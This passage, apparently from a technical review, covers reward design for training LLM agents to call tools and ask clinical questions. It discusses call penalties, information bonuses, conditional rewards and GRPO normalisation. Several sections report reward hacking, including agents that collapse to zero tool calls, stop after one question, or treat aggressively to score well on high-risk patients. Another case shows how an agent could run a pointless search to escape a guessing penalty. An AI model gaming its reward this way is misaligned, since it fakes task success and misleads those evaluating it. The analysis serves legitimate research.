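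*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) also used difficulty-aware penalties. On average across nine benchmarks, its three models made 18% to 25% fewer tool calls and performed 7% to 10% better than models trained with ordinary GRPO. Its method also encourages rollouts without tools, so the penalty is only part of the explanation.

Some agents already make so few tool calls that there are none to cut. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained only on accuracy made about one call per example. It called tools regularly only when its developers added an earlier training stage that rewarded tool use.

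### Which calls count as excess?

A fixed penalty per call does not account for how much information a case requires. Several methods therefore compare the agent's number of calls with the fewest that have produced a correct answer. OTC's version for GRPO records this minimum for each question. If the minimum is n and the agent makes m calls, the reward factor simplifies to sin(πm / (m + n)) when n is at least 1. Matching the minimum gives a factor of 1, and using twice as many calls gives 0.87.

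*LightSearcher* (2025) uses a reward that decays exponentially as the number of calls rises above a recorded minimum. *SAAS* (2026) penalizes every search if the question needs none. For other questions, it penalizes only searches beyond the fewest used in any correct rollout from the current group.

A lucky guess can distort this standard. Suppose one rollout diagnoses appendicitis from the history alone and happens to be right. The minimum for that patient becomes zero, and the blood count and CT scan in the other rollouts count as excess. If the method keeps the minimum permanently, later rollouts cannot raise it.

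A call penalty can also lead an agent to stop using tools. When Ye and colleagues reimplemented OTC on a 27-billion-parameter model, the average number of calls fell to 0.01 per rollout after 300 training steps. Once every rollout in a group makes no calls, the penalty no longer distinguishes between them, so it gives the agent no incentive to resume using tools. The same thing happened in a longer run, where success on the training questions also fell. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models did not stop using tools.

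Their own method, CARE-PO, fixes a budget B for each question before training. A language model estimates it from a successful transcript and lists the evidence that the question requires. The agent's cost is

u = (calls + repeated calls) / B + share of the evidence not found,

and for a correct answer the reward is 1 + 0.5 × tanh(γ(1 − u)), where γ sets how steeply it falls. With a budget of four and γ = 1, a correct answer earns 1.23 if the agent finds all the evidence in two calls and 0.62 if it takes eight different calls. A correct guess without any calls earns 1, because the missing evidence counts as a full budget. Under OTC, a correct guess always earns the maximum.

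They also add the successful transcript to each GRPO group. If the model's own rollouts all fail without searching, the group still contains an example with a higher reward.

During training, the prompt contains a tag for low or high effort, and each call carries a larger penalty under the low tag. The same model can then work at either level. The table gives success rates on GAIA, with average calls in brackets.

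| Model size | Untrained | OTC | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5% (8.27) | 28.1% (4.14) | 31.9% (5.01) | 31.9% (7.60) |
| 9 billion | 40.2% (8.26) | 40.6% (5.01) | 39.8% (3.42) | 43.8% (4.44) |
| 27 billion | 51.3% (10.66) | 52.1% (5.57) | 57.4% (5.20) | 54.7% (6.12) |

The OTC result for the largest model comes from a checkpoint before the collapse. Ye and colleagues did not train a version on correctness alone, so the table can't be used to separate the effect of the penalty from that of reinforcement learning in general.

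Instructions worked much less well without training. Stating a call budget in the prompt lowered the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate to 35.4% and slightly increased its number of calls. Without training, the low-effort tag reduced calls by 1.25 and success by 3.2 percentage points, while the trained model made 4.84 fewer calls and lost only 0.4 points under the same tag.

Much of the saving came from rollouts in which the untrained model had been repeating itself. Calls in rollouts that ran to the limit fell from 3.11 to 0.28 per question, accounting for more than half of the total reduction at low effort. A judge classified 58% of the removed calls as repeats, but 21% as necessary.

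Dropping necessary calls hurt performance more on shorter tasks. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where most questions require only two facts, the 9-billion-parameter model's success rate fell from 75.8% without training to 63.2% at low effort and 70.4% at high effort. The 4- and 27-billion-parameter models, which cut their calls less sharply, showed no significant drop in success rate on this or three similar benchmarks.

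## A controlled study of question costs and information rewards

When a turn penalty makes an agent ask fewer questions, it is usually hard to tell whether the agent still asks enough, because nobody knows how many each case needs. Murphy and Saenz used artificial cases, so they could calculate the best possible policy and compare the trained agents with it.

### Three tasks with a known best policy

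In each task, the agent asks about one finding at a time and then commits to a clinical action.

| Task | Decision | Hidden state | Findings | Final actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refill triage | whether to approve, change, deny or escalate a prescription refill | severity (none, moderate or high) | 12 | 5 |
| Diagnostics | how urgently to treat chest or abdominal pain | severity (none, moderate or high) | 18 | 5 |
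| Dosing | no, reduced or full treatment to prevent blood clots | clot risk and bleeding risk (nine combinations) | 6 | 3 |

In one diagnostics case, an adult has acute chest pain. The best policy asks about troponin (a blood marker of heart damage), signs of poor blood flow on the ECG, severe breathlessness and low blood pressure. All four are present, so the policy chooses emergency treatment, which has a utility of 0.95. Each question reduces the reward by 0.03, so the final reward is 0.95 − 0.12 = 0.83.

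Murphy and Saenz call this best policy the oracle. It has access to how common each finding is in each hidden state, but it has to ask about the patient's findings like any other agent.

They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter medical model, MedGemma, on 300 cases per task, with 60 updates in a typical run. They then tested it on new cases, usually 60, with 12 rollouts per case. The test scores below exclude shaping.

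Real consultations would be harder, because the simulated patients never give vague or conflicting answers. Changing the hand-set utilities could also change the best number of questions to ask.

### Two checks before training

Murphy and Saenz ran two checks to see whether reinforcement learning had a realistic chance of helping.

The first compares the oracle's expected reward with that of the best single action chosen without asking any questions. The difference was 0.161 in diagnostics and 0.075 in dosing. In dosing, the answers change the best action in 85% of cases and raise the average utility by about 0.16, but the oracle asks 2.8 questions on average, which lowers its reward by 0.08.

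The second check is whether the untrained model ever behaves well. A case counts as supported if at least one of the model's 12 rollouts gets a reward within 0.03 of the oracle's. By this measure, 35% of diagnostics cases and 52% of dosing cases were supported.

A model can have high support and still be unreliable. If each rollout has a 10% chance of qualifying, the chance that at least one of 12 qualifies is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. A lucky guess after one question can also qualify, because the test depends only on the reward.

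Failing either check is a reason not to start reinforcement learning, but training can still fail when both checks pass. Diagnostics passed both, and training still made the agent investigate less.

### Diagnostics: fewer questions and a higher score

In diagnostics, the oracle asks 3.9 questions on average. The fourth column adds question costs back to the overall value to show how good the final decisions were.

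| Training | Questions | Overall value | Value before question costs | High-risk value | Supported moderate cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.251 | 0.33 | 0.160 | 26% |
| Outcome and question cost | 1.8 | 0.285 | 0.34 | 0.098 | 38% |
| Same, plus information bonus | 2.1 | 0.313 | 0.38 | 0.157 | 67% |
| Asking and committing trained separately, step 40 | 4.4 | 0.329 | 0.46 | 0.248 | 63% |
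| Asking and committing trained separately, step 60 | 5.0 | 0.304 | 0.45 | 0.158 | 74% |

Training on outcome and question cost raised the overall value by 0.034. About 0.020 of this came from asking fewer questions, and 0.014 from better final decisions.

In one emergency, the oracle asked four questions and earned 0.83. The trained agent's most common response, in six of 12 rollouts, was to ask one question and admit the patient, which earned 0.17. Asking three more questions would have reduced the reward by 0.09 but allowed the agent to choose an action worth 0.75 more.

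Such failures barely affect the overall value because only two of the 60 test cases were high-risk. The fall in high-risk value from 0.160 to 0.098 lowered the overall average by about 0.002, a tenth of the agent's reduction in question costs.

The information bonus for reducing entropy, with a weight of 0.2, raised the overall value to 0.313. But the gain is about as large as the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.027 without the bonus and 0.024 with it, over three runs each. The 35 moderate cases provide better evidence, since their supported share rose from 38% to 67%.

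The high-risk results are much weaker evidence. With the bonus, high-risk value was about the same as before training, so at best the bonus prevented a decline. The untrained model solved one of the two high-risk cases in at least one rollout. One of the three runs without the bonus lost that ability, while all three runs with the bonus kept it. Even with the bonus, the agents asked only 1.1 to 1.5 questions on these cases.

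The bonus may have been too small to encourage a full investigation. Judging by the mix of severities in the test cases, the initial entropy was about 0.80 nats. Removing all of it would earn a bonus of 0.16, only slightly more than the 0.12 deducted for 3.9 questions.

### Why does the agent ask too little?

The agent asks few questions because training failed to find the better policy. The oracle maximises the same reward that the agent was trained on and asks more than twice as many questions, so the penalty did not make it optimal to ask as little as the agent does, though a penalty can have that effect.

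One likely reason is that dropping a question always avoids the 0.03 penalty, while asking it helps only if the agent uses the answer well. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a trap. An agent that uses answers poorly gets little reward for asking good questions, and if its questions are poor, it gets little practice at using the answers.

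They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model on MediQ, a task in which an agent questions a simulated patient. Training on the outcome raised the reward, but the agent didn't learn more new facts per question. Replacing all the patient's replies with "Unknown" lowered the untrained agent's score from 41.25 to 30.50, but the trained agent's only from 61.00 to 55.50. The trained agent was better at the task but depended less on what the patient told it.

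Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, directly rewarded the choice between continuing and committing to an answer. They trained three vision-language models on visual puzzles, such as lifting cups to find a hidden object. The simulator tracks which answers are still consistent with the evidence. If the object could be under either of two cups, guessing earns about −7, even if the guess is right, while lifting another cup earns about 0.

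Across the three benchmarks, the untrained models gave 76% to 87% of their answers before they had enough evidence. After GRPO on the outcome alone, the range was 73% to 89%. With the new reward, it fell to 44% to 46%, and accuracy was 17.1 percentage points higher on average than before training. The agents trained with the new reward did better because they took more steps before answering, though their individual steps were no more informative than before.

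Outcome-only training in that experiment probably had problems besides premature answers, since all-fail groups made up 19% to 53% of groups after 50 updates. The new reward requires a simulator that can calculate which answers remain possible, at least during training.

### Training asking and committing separately

Another solution to this circular problem is to train the two skills separately. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) describes the same problem in an earlier kind of agent and presents a method called DREAM. Murphy and Saenz adapted the idea for a single language model.

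In the asking phase, the agent can't commit, and its reward depends on how well the collected findings reveal the hidden state. In the committing phase, it chooses an action using only those findings, and its reward is the utility of that action. Each phase has its own updates. At test time, the agent asks first and then commits.

After 40 updates, this agent had the highest overall value in the diagnostics table and solved both high-risk cases in at least one rollout. But Murphy and Saenz picked this version because of its results on the test cases, so its scores are optimistic. They also trained the agent only once. By the end of training, its high-risk advantage had disappeared and it was asking 5.0 questions per case.

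The agent's final decisions were much better than those of the other agents, but its extra questions cancelled most of the benefit. The supported share of low-risk cases fell from 48% to 4%, mainly because it kept investigating patients who needed little attention. A likely reason is that neither phase, as described, penalizes questions.

### How large should the information bonus be?

Murphy and Saenz varied the weight on information in the dosing task. They suggest choosing a weight λ for which the bonus for a typical useful question at least covers its cost:

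λ × typical entropy reduction ≥ cost per question.

A useful dosing question removes about 0.33 nats. At λ = 0.03, it earns an information reward of only 0.01, below the question cost of 0.03. The reward rises to 0.033 at λ = 0.1, just above the cost, and to 0.066 at λ = 0.2, more than twice the cost.

| Weight λ | Questions | Rollouts with one question | Overall value | Value before question costs |
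|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.76 | 74% | −0.022 | 0.061 |
| 0 | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 | 0.030 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 | 0.027 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 | 0.044 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 | 0.032 |

The oracle asks 2.77 questions on average, and the agent trained at λ = 0.1 comes closest, with 2.67. But this agent's overall value is lower than that of the agents trained at 0 or 0.03. Compared with the agent trained without the bonus, it gains 0.014 from better final decisions but loses 0.038 to the cost of extra questions. Murphy and Saenz attribute this to the small benefit that even perfect questioning offers in the dosing task.

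If 62% of rollouts contain one question and the overall average is 2.67, the other 38% must average about 5.4 questions, and there are only six findings to ask about. The same calculation gives 5.4 at λ = 0 and 5.5 at λ = 0.2. The weight seems mainly to have changed how often the agent asked nearly everything instead of stopping after one question. So an average close to the oracle's does not show that the agent learned which patients needed more questions.

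The rule is still a useful starting point, because the number of questions rose sharply once the bonus covered the cost. But it cannot guarantee good questions, and a weight of 0.2 produced too many questions in dosing and too few in diagnostics. Each dosing result also comes from a single training run, so small differences in value may be due to chance.

Training can also make an agent test too often. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to read data files whose format was hidden. The model could test a formatting detail or run its code, and each action reduced the reward for a correct answer. After GRPO, the model always tested first, even when running the code carried a smaller penalty. When it also received estimated probabilities for the possible formats, it adapted to the penalties, and the average reward rose from 0.259 to 0.268.

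### Checking how the agent reached its decision

A high score for high-risk patients can also be misleading. In dosing, training on outcome and question cost raised the value for patients with a high clot risk from 0.396 to 0.627, but the agent did this by treating aggressively after very few questions. Full treatment has a utility of 1.40 for a patient with a high clot risk and a low bleeding risk, so treating almost everyone scores well in this group.

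Murphy and Saenz therefore audited the rollouts for seven kinds of failure.

| Failure | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Blind commitment | decides without asking for any relevant information |
| One-question collapse | keeps stopping after one question when the oracle would ask more |
| Premature commitment | acts before it has the findings needed to support the decision |
| Unsupported escalation | chooses an urgent action without the evidence for it |
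| Hedging | overuses a middle option that is acceptable for common cases |
| Over-gathering | asks far more than the oracle, especially about low-risk patients |
| High-risk regression | gets worse on high-risk cases while the overall value rises |

The audit classed the aggressive dosing agent as exploiting the reward, even though it had at least one good rollout for every high-clot patient.

Several of these checks need a standard for how much information a case requires. The oracle provides that standard in these tasks, but clinicians would have to supply it for real patients.

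### What happens after a careful warm-up?

In refill triage, Murphy and Saenz first fine-tuned the model on transcripts that demonstrated medication safety checks, then applied reinforcement learning.

| Training | Questions | Overall value | Value before question costs | High-risk value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 0.386 | 0.45 | 0.151 |
| Warm-up only | 2.8 | 0.318 | 0.40 | 0.195 |
| Warm-up, then outcome and question cost | 1.3 | 0.431 | 0.47 | 0.032 |
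| Warm-up, then information bonus as well | 1.6 | 0.415 | 0.46 | 0.043 |

The warm-up taught the model to ask more and improved its results on the seven high-risk cases. Reinforcement learning reversed both changes but raised the overall value. Early in training, the agent with the information bonus still had a high-risk value of 0.205, compared with −0.007 for the agent without it, but this advantage had almost vanished by the end.

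Murphy and Saenz say the overall value rose because the agent asked fewer questions. Without the bonus, however, asking fewer questions accounts for only 0.045 of the 0.113 gain. The rest came from final actions, which scored better on average but worse for high-risk patients.

They also tried to repair the diagnostics model whose warm-up had kept only 30% of the high-risk transcripts. They evaluated the results on 200 cases, 14 of which were high-risk.

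| Training | Questions | Overall value | High-risk value | Supported high-risk cases | Supported low-risk cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased warm-up | 3.0 | 0.337 | −0.285 | 100% | 92% |
| Then information bonus | 2.2 | 0.236 | 0.092 | 14% | 45% |
| Then asking and committing trained separately | 4.3 | 0.292 | 0.040 | 36% | 16% |

After the biased warm-up, the model handled each high-risk case well in at least one of 12 rollouts, but it usually handled these cases badly. Both reinforcement learning methods then avoided some of the worst outcomes but made good rollouts rarer, although they might have been expected to make them more common.

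Overall value also fell with both methods, but for different reasons. With the information bonus, the agent asked fewer questions but made worse decisions. With separate training, its decisions were about as good as before, and nearly all of the loss came from the extra questions. Each method had only one training run, and Murphy and Saenz did not test outcome-only training here. They suggest that closing such a gap may require more high-risk examples in the warm-up, more frequent sampling of high-risk cases, or separate rewards for those cases.

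## Combining the parts: sums, caps, conditions and constraints

Murphy and Saenz summed the parts of their reward, so they could adjust the balance only by changing a weight. Designers can also change how the parts combine.

### One patient, four rollouts, four rules

Let C be 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise, F the relevance score from 0 to 1, and n the number of turns.

The weighted sum here is C + 1.5F − 0.05n. A capped bonus limits how much relevance can add, here to 0.4, as in MedAction-RL. A conditional reward counts some parts only if another part reaches a threshold. In this example, the conditional reward is C × (1 + 1.5F − 0.05n), which is zero if the diagnosis is wrong. Multiplying by C switches the reward on or off when C is 0 or 1, and scales it when an answer can be partly right.

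A constrained objective maximises one quantity while limiting another, for example maximising accuracy with an average of at most six turns. Because the limit applies to an average, it does not give a single rollout a score. A common way to enforce it is a per-turn penalty that rises while the agent's average exceeds the limit. The last column assumes that this penalty has reached 0.05.

| Rollout | F | n | Weighted sum | Capped bonus | Conditional | Constraint |
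|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, poor tests | 0.2 | 4 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Wrong, good tests | 1.0 | 4 | 1.30 | 0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Right but long | 0.6 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| Right by guessing | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The weighted sum ranks the wrong diagnosis second. The other three rules rank it last but differ in how they order the rest. The long rollout comes first under the condition, and the guess comes first under the constraint, which doesn't include relevance. If the agent were within its six-turn limit, the turn penalty would fall to zero and the three correct rollouts would tie.

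A designer who adds rewards without explicit weights still weights them through the range of each reward. *Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) adds a correctness reward, a format reward and a length reward in this way.

### Paying for questions only when the answer is right

The main argument for a condition is that relevance credit can be easier to earn than a correct diagnosis. A smaller relevance weight would also rank the wrong rollout last, but it would make good tests count for less among the correct rollouts too, whereas a condition lets the designer keep a large weight.

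Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning While Asking*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to ask the user for missing information while it reasons. A correct answer earns a base score S. If the model also asked n questions, it earns a further

S × H × (N − n) / (N − 1),

where H is a judge's rating of how helpful the questions were, from 0 to 1, and N is the maximum number of turns. With a limit of five, one fully helpful question doubles the reward, two raise it by 75%, and five add nothing. A wrong answer earns 0 however good the questions were.

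On mathematics problems with missing details, this reward gave 32.7% accuracy and an average of 1.80 turns. Without the part that scores questions, accuracy was 27.5% and the average was 2.04 turns. Scoring questions only on helpfulness raised the average to 2.63 turns. Scoring only their number, with fewer being better, lowered accuracy to 25.1% because the model answered too early. These results support scoring both the quality and the number of questions. They do not test the condition, because no version rewarded good questions after a wrong answer.

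Under Chen and colleagues' formula, a correct answer earns more after one clarifying question than after none, provided the judge finds the question at all helpful. This conflicts with their argument that the reward encourages the model to answer clear requests directly. On a separate set of labelled questions, their model asked for clarification on 49.5% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 15.4% for GPT-4o. It answered only 70.5% of the clear ones directly, compared with 95.6% for GPT-4o. One would expect this formula to lead to some unnecessary clarifying questions.

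Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared multiplying with adding in *TAMTRL*. Their agent reads a long document in chunks, rewrites a short memory after each one, then answers a question from the memory alone. To score each memory, they show the same model only the relevant passages and measure the average probability it assigns to the words of the memory. They rescale these scores to run from 0 to 1. The table gives average results on seven benchmarks.

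| Reward for each turn | 0.6-billion-parameter model | 1.7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 37.3 | 40.2 |
| Memory score plus final answer | 19.2 | 38.0 |
| Memory score times final answer | 39.3 | 43.2 |

Adding the memory score to the reward gave worse results than leaving it out, while multiplying the reward by it gave better results. Wang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the sum created two competing objectives and that the parts differed in size, which made the updates noisier. They added the parts at equal weight, so a smaller weight on the memory score might have closed some of the gap. The worse results did not come from wrong rollouts outranking correct ones, because both parts run from 0 to 1 and a turn in a correct rollout therefore always earned at least as much as a turn in a wrong one.

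Multiplication also has a drawback, because the turn with the lowest memory score in the batch gets a reward of 0 even if the final answer is right, the same as it would for a wrong answer.

### What a condition does to good work that fails

When every rollout in a group fails, a conditional reward gives them all 0, so a rollout with good tests scores no higher than one with no tests. This matters most early in training and on hard cases, when the agent most needs help choosing tests.

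The condition can also do harm in mixed groups. The four conditional scores in the example average 0.875, so GRPO most strongly discourages the rollout that had a perfect set of tests but a wrong diagnosis. It mildly encourages the guess, which scores 1.00. Under the weighted sum, the average is 1.20, and the update encourages the good tests and discourages the guess. Over many cases, good tests should lead to more correct diagnoses, so the condition should eventually favour them, but this may take a long time if the model is poor at reading results.

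As a compromise, a cap rewards good tests after a wrong diagnosis, but always less than a correct diagnosis. *AdaReasoner* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2026) goes further and reverses the condition, so that tool use counts only when the answer is wrong. Its agent uses image tools to solve visual puzzles and answer questions about screenshots. A correct answer earns the full reward with or without tools, and a wrong answer earns partial credit that depends on how well the agent used them. This is meant to make tools a fallback for when the agent is unsure, without rewarding unnecessary calls when it can answer directly.

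The tool score runs from 0 to 4. A call earns 1 point for correct structure and a second for naming a tool that exists. It then earns up to 1 point for correct parameter names and, if they are all correct, up to 1 more for suitable values. A call with two correct parameter names but only one suitable value therefore scores 3.5. The software averages the scores over all calls, and one badly formatted turn reduces the whole reward to zero.

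This score mostly measures whether a call is valid, which is a weaker standard than relevance. It would give credit for a correctly written knee X-ray order even if the patient had appendicitis. A diagnostic version would need to replace it with one of the relevance measures.

Song and colleagues introduced a route-finding tool during reinforcement learning, and the agent learned to drop it where it didn't help. On navigation puzzles, tool use rose to more than one call per puzzle. On puzzles that asked only whether a given route was safe, the agent tried the tool at first and then almost stopped using it. The agent with the tool scored 96.3 on navigation, while a similar agent that never had it scored 44.8. These comparisons vary the available tools but not the reward, so they don't show how much the credit for wrong answers contributed.

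### Penalising lucky guesses

A condition on correctness does nothing about correct guesses. Wang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *VideoGym*, address them directly. Their agent answers multiple-choice questions about long videos by searching transcripts, images and a graph of people and events, with a limit of ten turns. The reward is

R = C × (1 + 0.3b − 0.2g) − 0.3c.

Here b is the share of searches that returned text matching the correct option, and g is 1 if the agent answered without searching and 0 otherwise. The cost c combines the number of turns, running out of turns, blocked actions and formatting errors.

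Before the deduction for turns, a correct guess earns 0.8, a correct answer after a useless search earns 1, and a correct answer after only successful searches earns 1.3. The 0.2 penalty for guessing is easy to avoid. If the turn count is measured as a share of the ten-turn limit, an extra turn lowers the reward by only 0.006, so an agent that has already chosen its answer can gain almost 0.2 by running one pointless search first. The evidence bonus gives the agent a reason to make that search useful. But because b is the share of searches that succeed, a second search that finds nothing halves the bonus, which discourages the agent from checking an answer it has already found support for.

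The penalty c is outside the condition, so it applies to wrong answers too. If every rollout in a group is wrong, the shortest one gets the highest score, and the agent learns to give up sooner on hard questions. Chen and colleagues put the penalty inside the condition, which removes that incentive but also lets the agent waste turns without penalty on questions it will get wrong.

Wang, Yun and colleagues raised average accuracy from 60.4% to 64.8% by changing the agent's training questions. Both agents trained with the same reward, so this gain is not evidence for the penalty. More relevantly, annotators checked on 160 questions whether the agent had seen enough of the video to justify its answer. The better agent was correct on 69.4% of the questions and both correct and justified on 67.5%, so it gave correct answers without sufficient evidence on only 1.9%. This low rate is encouraging,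 but the other agent in the check also trained with the penalty and had a rate of only 2.5%, so the penalty may not be the reason.

### Lowering a weight or adding a condition

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested both ways of giving one reward priority over another. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. The model quickly learned to keep its responses short, which is much easier than solving the problems.

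To give correctness priority, the GDPO paper lowered the weight on length in steps from 1 to 0.25. Separately, it made the length reward conditional, so that only correct answers could earn it. It ran every version with both GRPO and its own method, GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. The table gives results on the AIME mathematics competition. The untrained model was 55.4% accurate and exceeded the length limit in 85.6% of its responses.

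| Length reward | Weight | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: too long | GDPO: accuracy | GDPO: too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any short answer | 1 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Any short answer | 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| Any short answer | 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |
| Short correct answers only | 1 | 53.3% | 29.2% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| Short correct answers only | 0.25 | 56.8% | 51.2% | 57.7% | 32.8% |

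Halving the weight barely changed how often GRPO's responses exceeded the length limit, and even at a quarter of the original weight, almost all of them stayed within it. Adding the condition had a much larger effect. It also made the effect of lowering the weight more predictable, with long responses becoming steadily more common as the weight fell.

One likely reason is that when every answer in a group is wrong, the rollouts' rewards differ only because of length, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies that difference even if the length reward has a small weight. If the length reward is conditional on a correct answer, all the wrong answers earn 0 and length has no influence. This lack of guidance among wrong answers is a risk for a relevance reward but an advantage for a length reward, because it stops the agent from learning to fail quickly.

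Liu, Dong and colleagues conclude that a condition enforces priorities better than a weight. Their results support this for GDPO, where adding the condition at full weight raised average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.8% to 70.4%. With GRPO at full weight, the condition left average accuracy at 68.3% and raised the share of responses that were too long from 0.9% to 10.7%. Lowering the weight to 0.25 without the condition worked better on both measures, with 68.8% accuracy and 2.1% of responses too long. The condition improved GRPO's accuracy only when the weight was also lowered. At 0.25, average accuracy reached 70.6%, but 20.2% of responses were too long.

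The experiment used single responses, not conversations, but the same problem probably arises with turn costs, since stopping early is also much easier than making a correct diagnosis.

### Trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

Even a perfectly trained agent can miss a useful policy if its reward is a weighted sum. Suppose a diagnostic agent could learn one of three policies.

| Policy | Accuracy | Average turns | Value at 0.02 per turn | Value at 0.03 per turn | Value at 0.04 per turn |
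|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 60% | 2 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Medium | 70% | 6 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Thorough | 85% | 10 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The medium policy is efficient, meaning that neither alternative is both more accurate and shorter, but no per-turn penalty makes it the best of the three. It beats the quick policy only if the penalty is below 0.10/4 = 0.025, and it beats the thorough policy only if the penalty is above 0.15/4 = 0.0375. As the penalty rises, the best policy switches directly from thorough to quick at about 0.031.

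On a graph of accuracy against turns, the medium policy lies below the straight line between the other two. A weighted sum of accuracy and turns never ranks such a policy first, whatever the weights. A designer who tries several weights and sees the agent jump from ten turns to two might wrongly conclude that nothing in between is possible.

A limit of six turns on average excludes the thorough policy, and the medium policy is the more accurate of the remaining two. But an agent that chose at random between quick and thorough for each patient could also average six turns, and it would be right 72.5% of the time, which is better than the medium policy. If only averages matter, nothing is lost when the weighted sum doesn't select the medium policy. However, random choice would give half the patients a hurried workup. A designer who objects to that needs a limit for each patient, and the medium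 policy is the most accurate one that meets it.

### How a constraint sets its own weight

The standard way to train under a constraint uses a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that the algorithm adjusts itself. For a limit of six turns, each rollout gets the score

C − λ(n − 6),

where λ is the multiplier. After each batch, the algorithm updates it by

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average turns − 6)),

where η is a small step size. If the agent takes too many turns, λ rises and turns become more expensive. If it takes fewer than six, λ falls, and it stops at zero because there is no reason to reward extra turns. Within a GRPO group, the constant 6λ cancels, which leaves an ordinary turn cost of λ.

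Suppose λ is 0.02, η is 0.002 and the agent averages nine turns. λ then rises to 0.02 + 0.002 × 3 = 0.026. If the average later drops to five turns, λ falls by 0.002.

The designer sets an acceptable number of turns instead of guessing how much accuracy a turn is worth. The final value of λ can also help the designer decide whether that limit is too strict. If training settles at 0.03, allowing one more turn per case would raise accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The same method can enforce a minimum, such as catching at least 95% of emergencies.

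The multiplier method has the same limits as a weighted sum, because at any moment the agent is still training on one. With the three policies above and a step size of 0.005, an agent that always adopted the best policy would keep switching between two of them. At λ = 0.02 it would choose the thorough policy and take ten turns, which would raise λ to 0.04. It would then choose the quick policy and take two turns, which would lower λ to 0.02 again. The agent would average six turns over training, but every saved version would take either two or ten. Real models change more gradually, and smaller steps reduce the swings. An impossible target causes a worse problem, because λ keeps rising until the turn cost outweighs correctness.

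Liu, Dong and colleagues point to two other methods that adjust the balance during training. *Safe RLHF* (2023) changes the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness as a chat model trains. *Thinking Fast and Right* (Su and Cardie, 2025) adjusts the trade-off between accuracy and response length according to how well the model performs.

An algorithm can also keep the reward unchanged and adjust how often each kind of case appears. VideoGym trains more on question types the agent often gets wrong. Using the same bank of questions, equal practice on all types gave 62.0% accuracy, continuous adjustment gave 64.4%, and a fixed mixture copied from the average of an earlier adaptive run gave 63.9%. Most of the benefit therefore came from finding a good mixture, and the remaining 0.5 percentage points are about as large as the variation between training runs.

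## How normalisation changes the weights during training

GRPO divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, which can unintentionally change the effective weights, whereas a Lagrange multiplier changes a weight by design. For example, a weight of 0.5 on relevant tests may barely affect the update for one patient but determine the whole update for another.

### Weight times spread

Suppose the reward is C + 0.5F, where C is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and F is the F1 overlap with the documented tests. Four rollouts have F1 scores of 0.30, 0.34, 0.36 and 0.40, and only the first two reach the right diagnosis. The total scores are 1.15, 1.17, 0.18 and 0.20, which give advantages of 0.98, 1.02, −1.02 and −0.98. These advantages depend almost entirely on whether the diagnosis is correct.

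The influence of each part of the reward within a group depends on its weight times its standard deviation. Here the standard deviation is 0.5 for C and 0.036 for F, and weighting reduces the latter to 0.018. The relevance reward therefore has about 4% as much influence as correctness, although its weight is half as large. If the F1 scores had been 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.80, it would have had 27% as much influence at the same weight.

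If all four diagnoses are wrong, C has no spread, and only the tests separate the rollouts.

| F1 | Score at weight 0.5 | Score at weight 0.05 | Advantage at either weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.0150 | −1.39 |
| 0.34 | 0.170 | 0.0170 | −0.28 |
| 0.36 | 0.180 | 0.0180 | 0.28 |
| 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.0200 | 1.39 |

The weight multiplies both the differences between scores and their standard deviation, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. A given difference in F1 now changes the advantage 27 times as much as it did in the mixed group. This helps if better tests lead to better diagnoses, but a difference of 0.04 may also reflect a gap in the patient's record or an inconsistent judge, and the update magnifies those errors too.

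Normalisation has the same effect on turn costs. Suppose all four rollouts in a group admit the patient, after one, two, two and three questions. The advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 whether a question costs 0.03 or 0.003. This may be one reason why Murphy and Saenz's agents asked too few questions. If so, a smaller cost would not have helped in groups like this one.

Normalisation cancels only a factor shared by all the reward terms that vary within a group. When every attempt in a group fails but the test and turn terms both vary, the ratio between their weights still matters, while raising the weight on correctness has no effect.

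### A small reward that took over training

Wang (2026) studied an extreme case of this in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. The agents played ALFWorld, a text game where players do household tasks by typing commands. They had at most 50 steps to complete a task. Success earned 10 points, failure earned 0, and each invalid command lost 0.1.

At every step, the agent also predicted a few features of its next observation, such as its location and the state of a container. A program compared the prediction with what the agent then saw and scored its accuracy, Φ, from 0 to 1. The extra reward at step t was

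λ(Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁),

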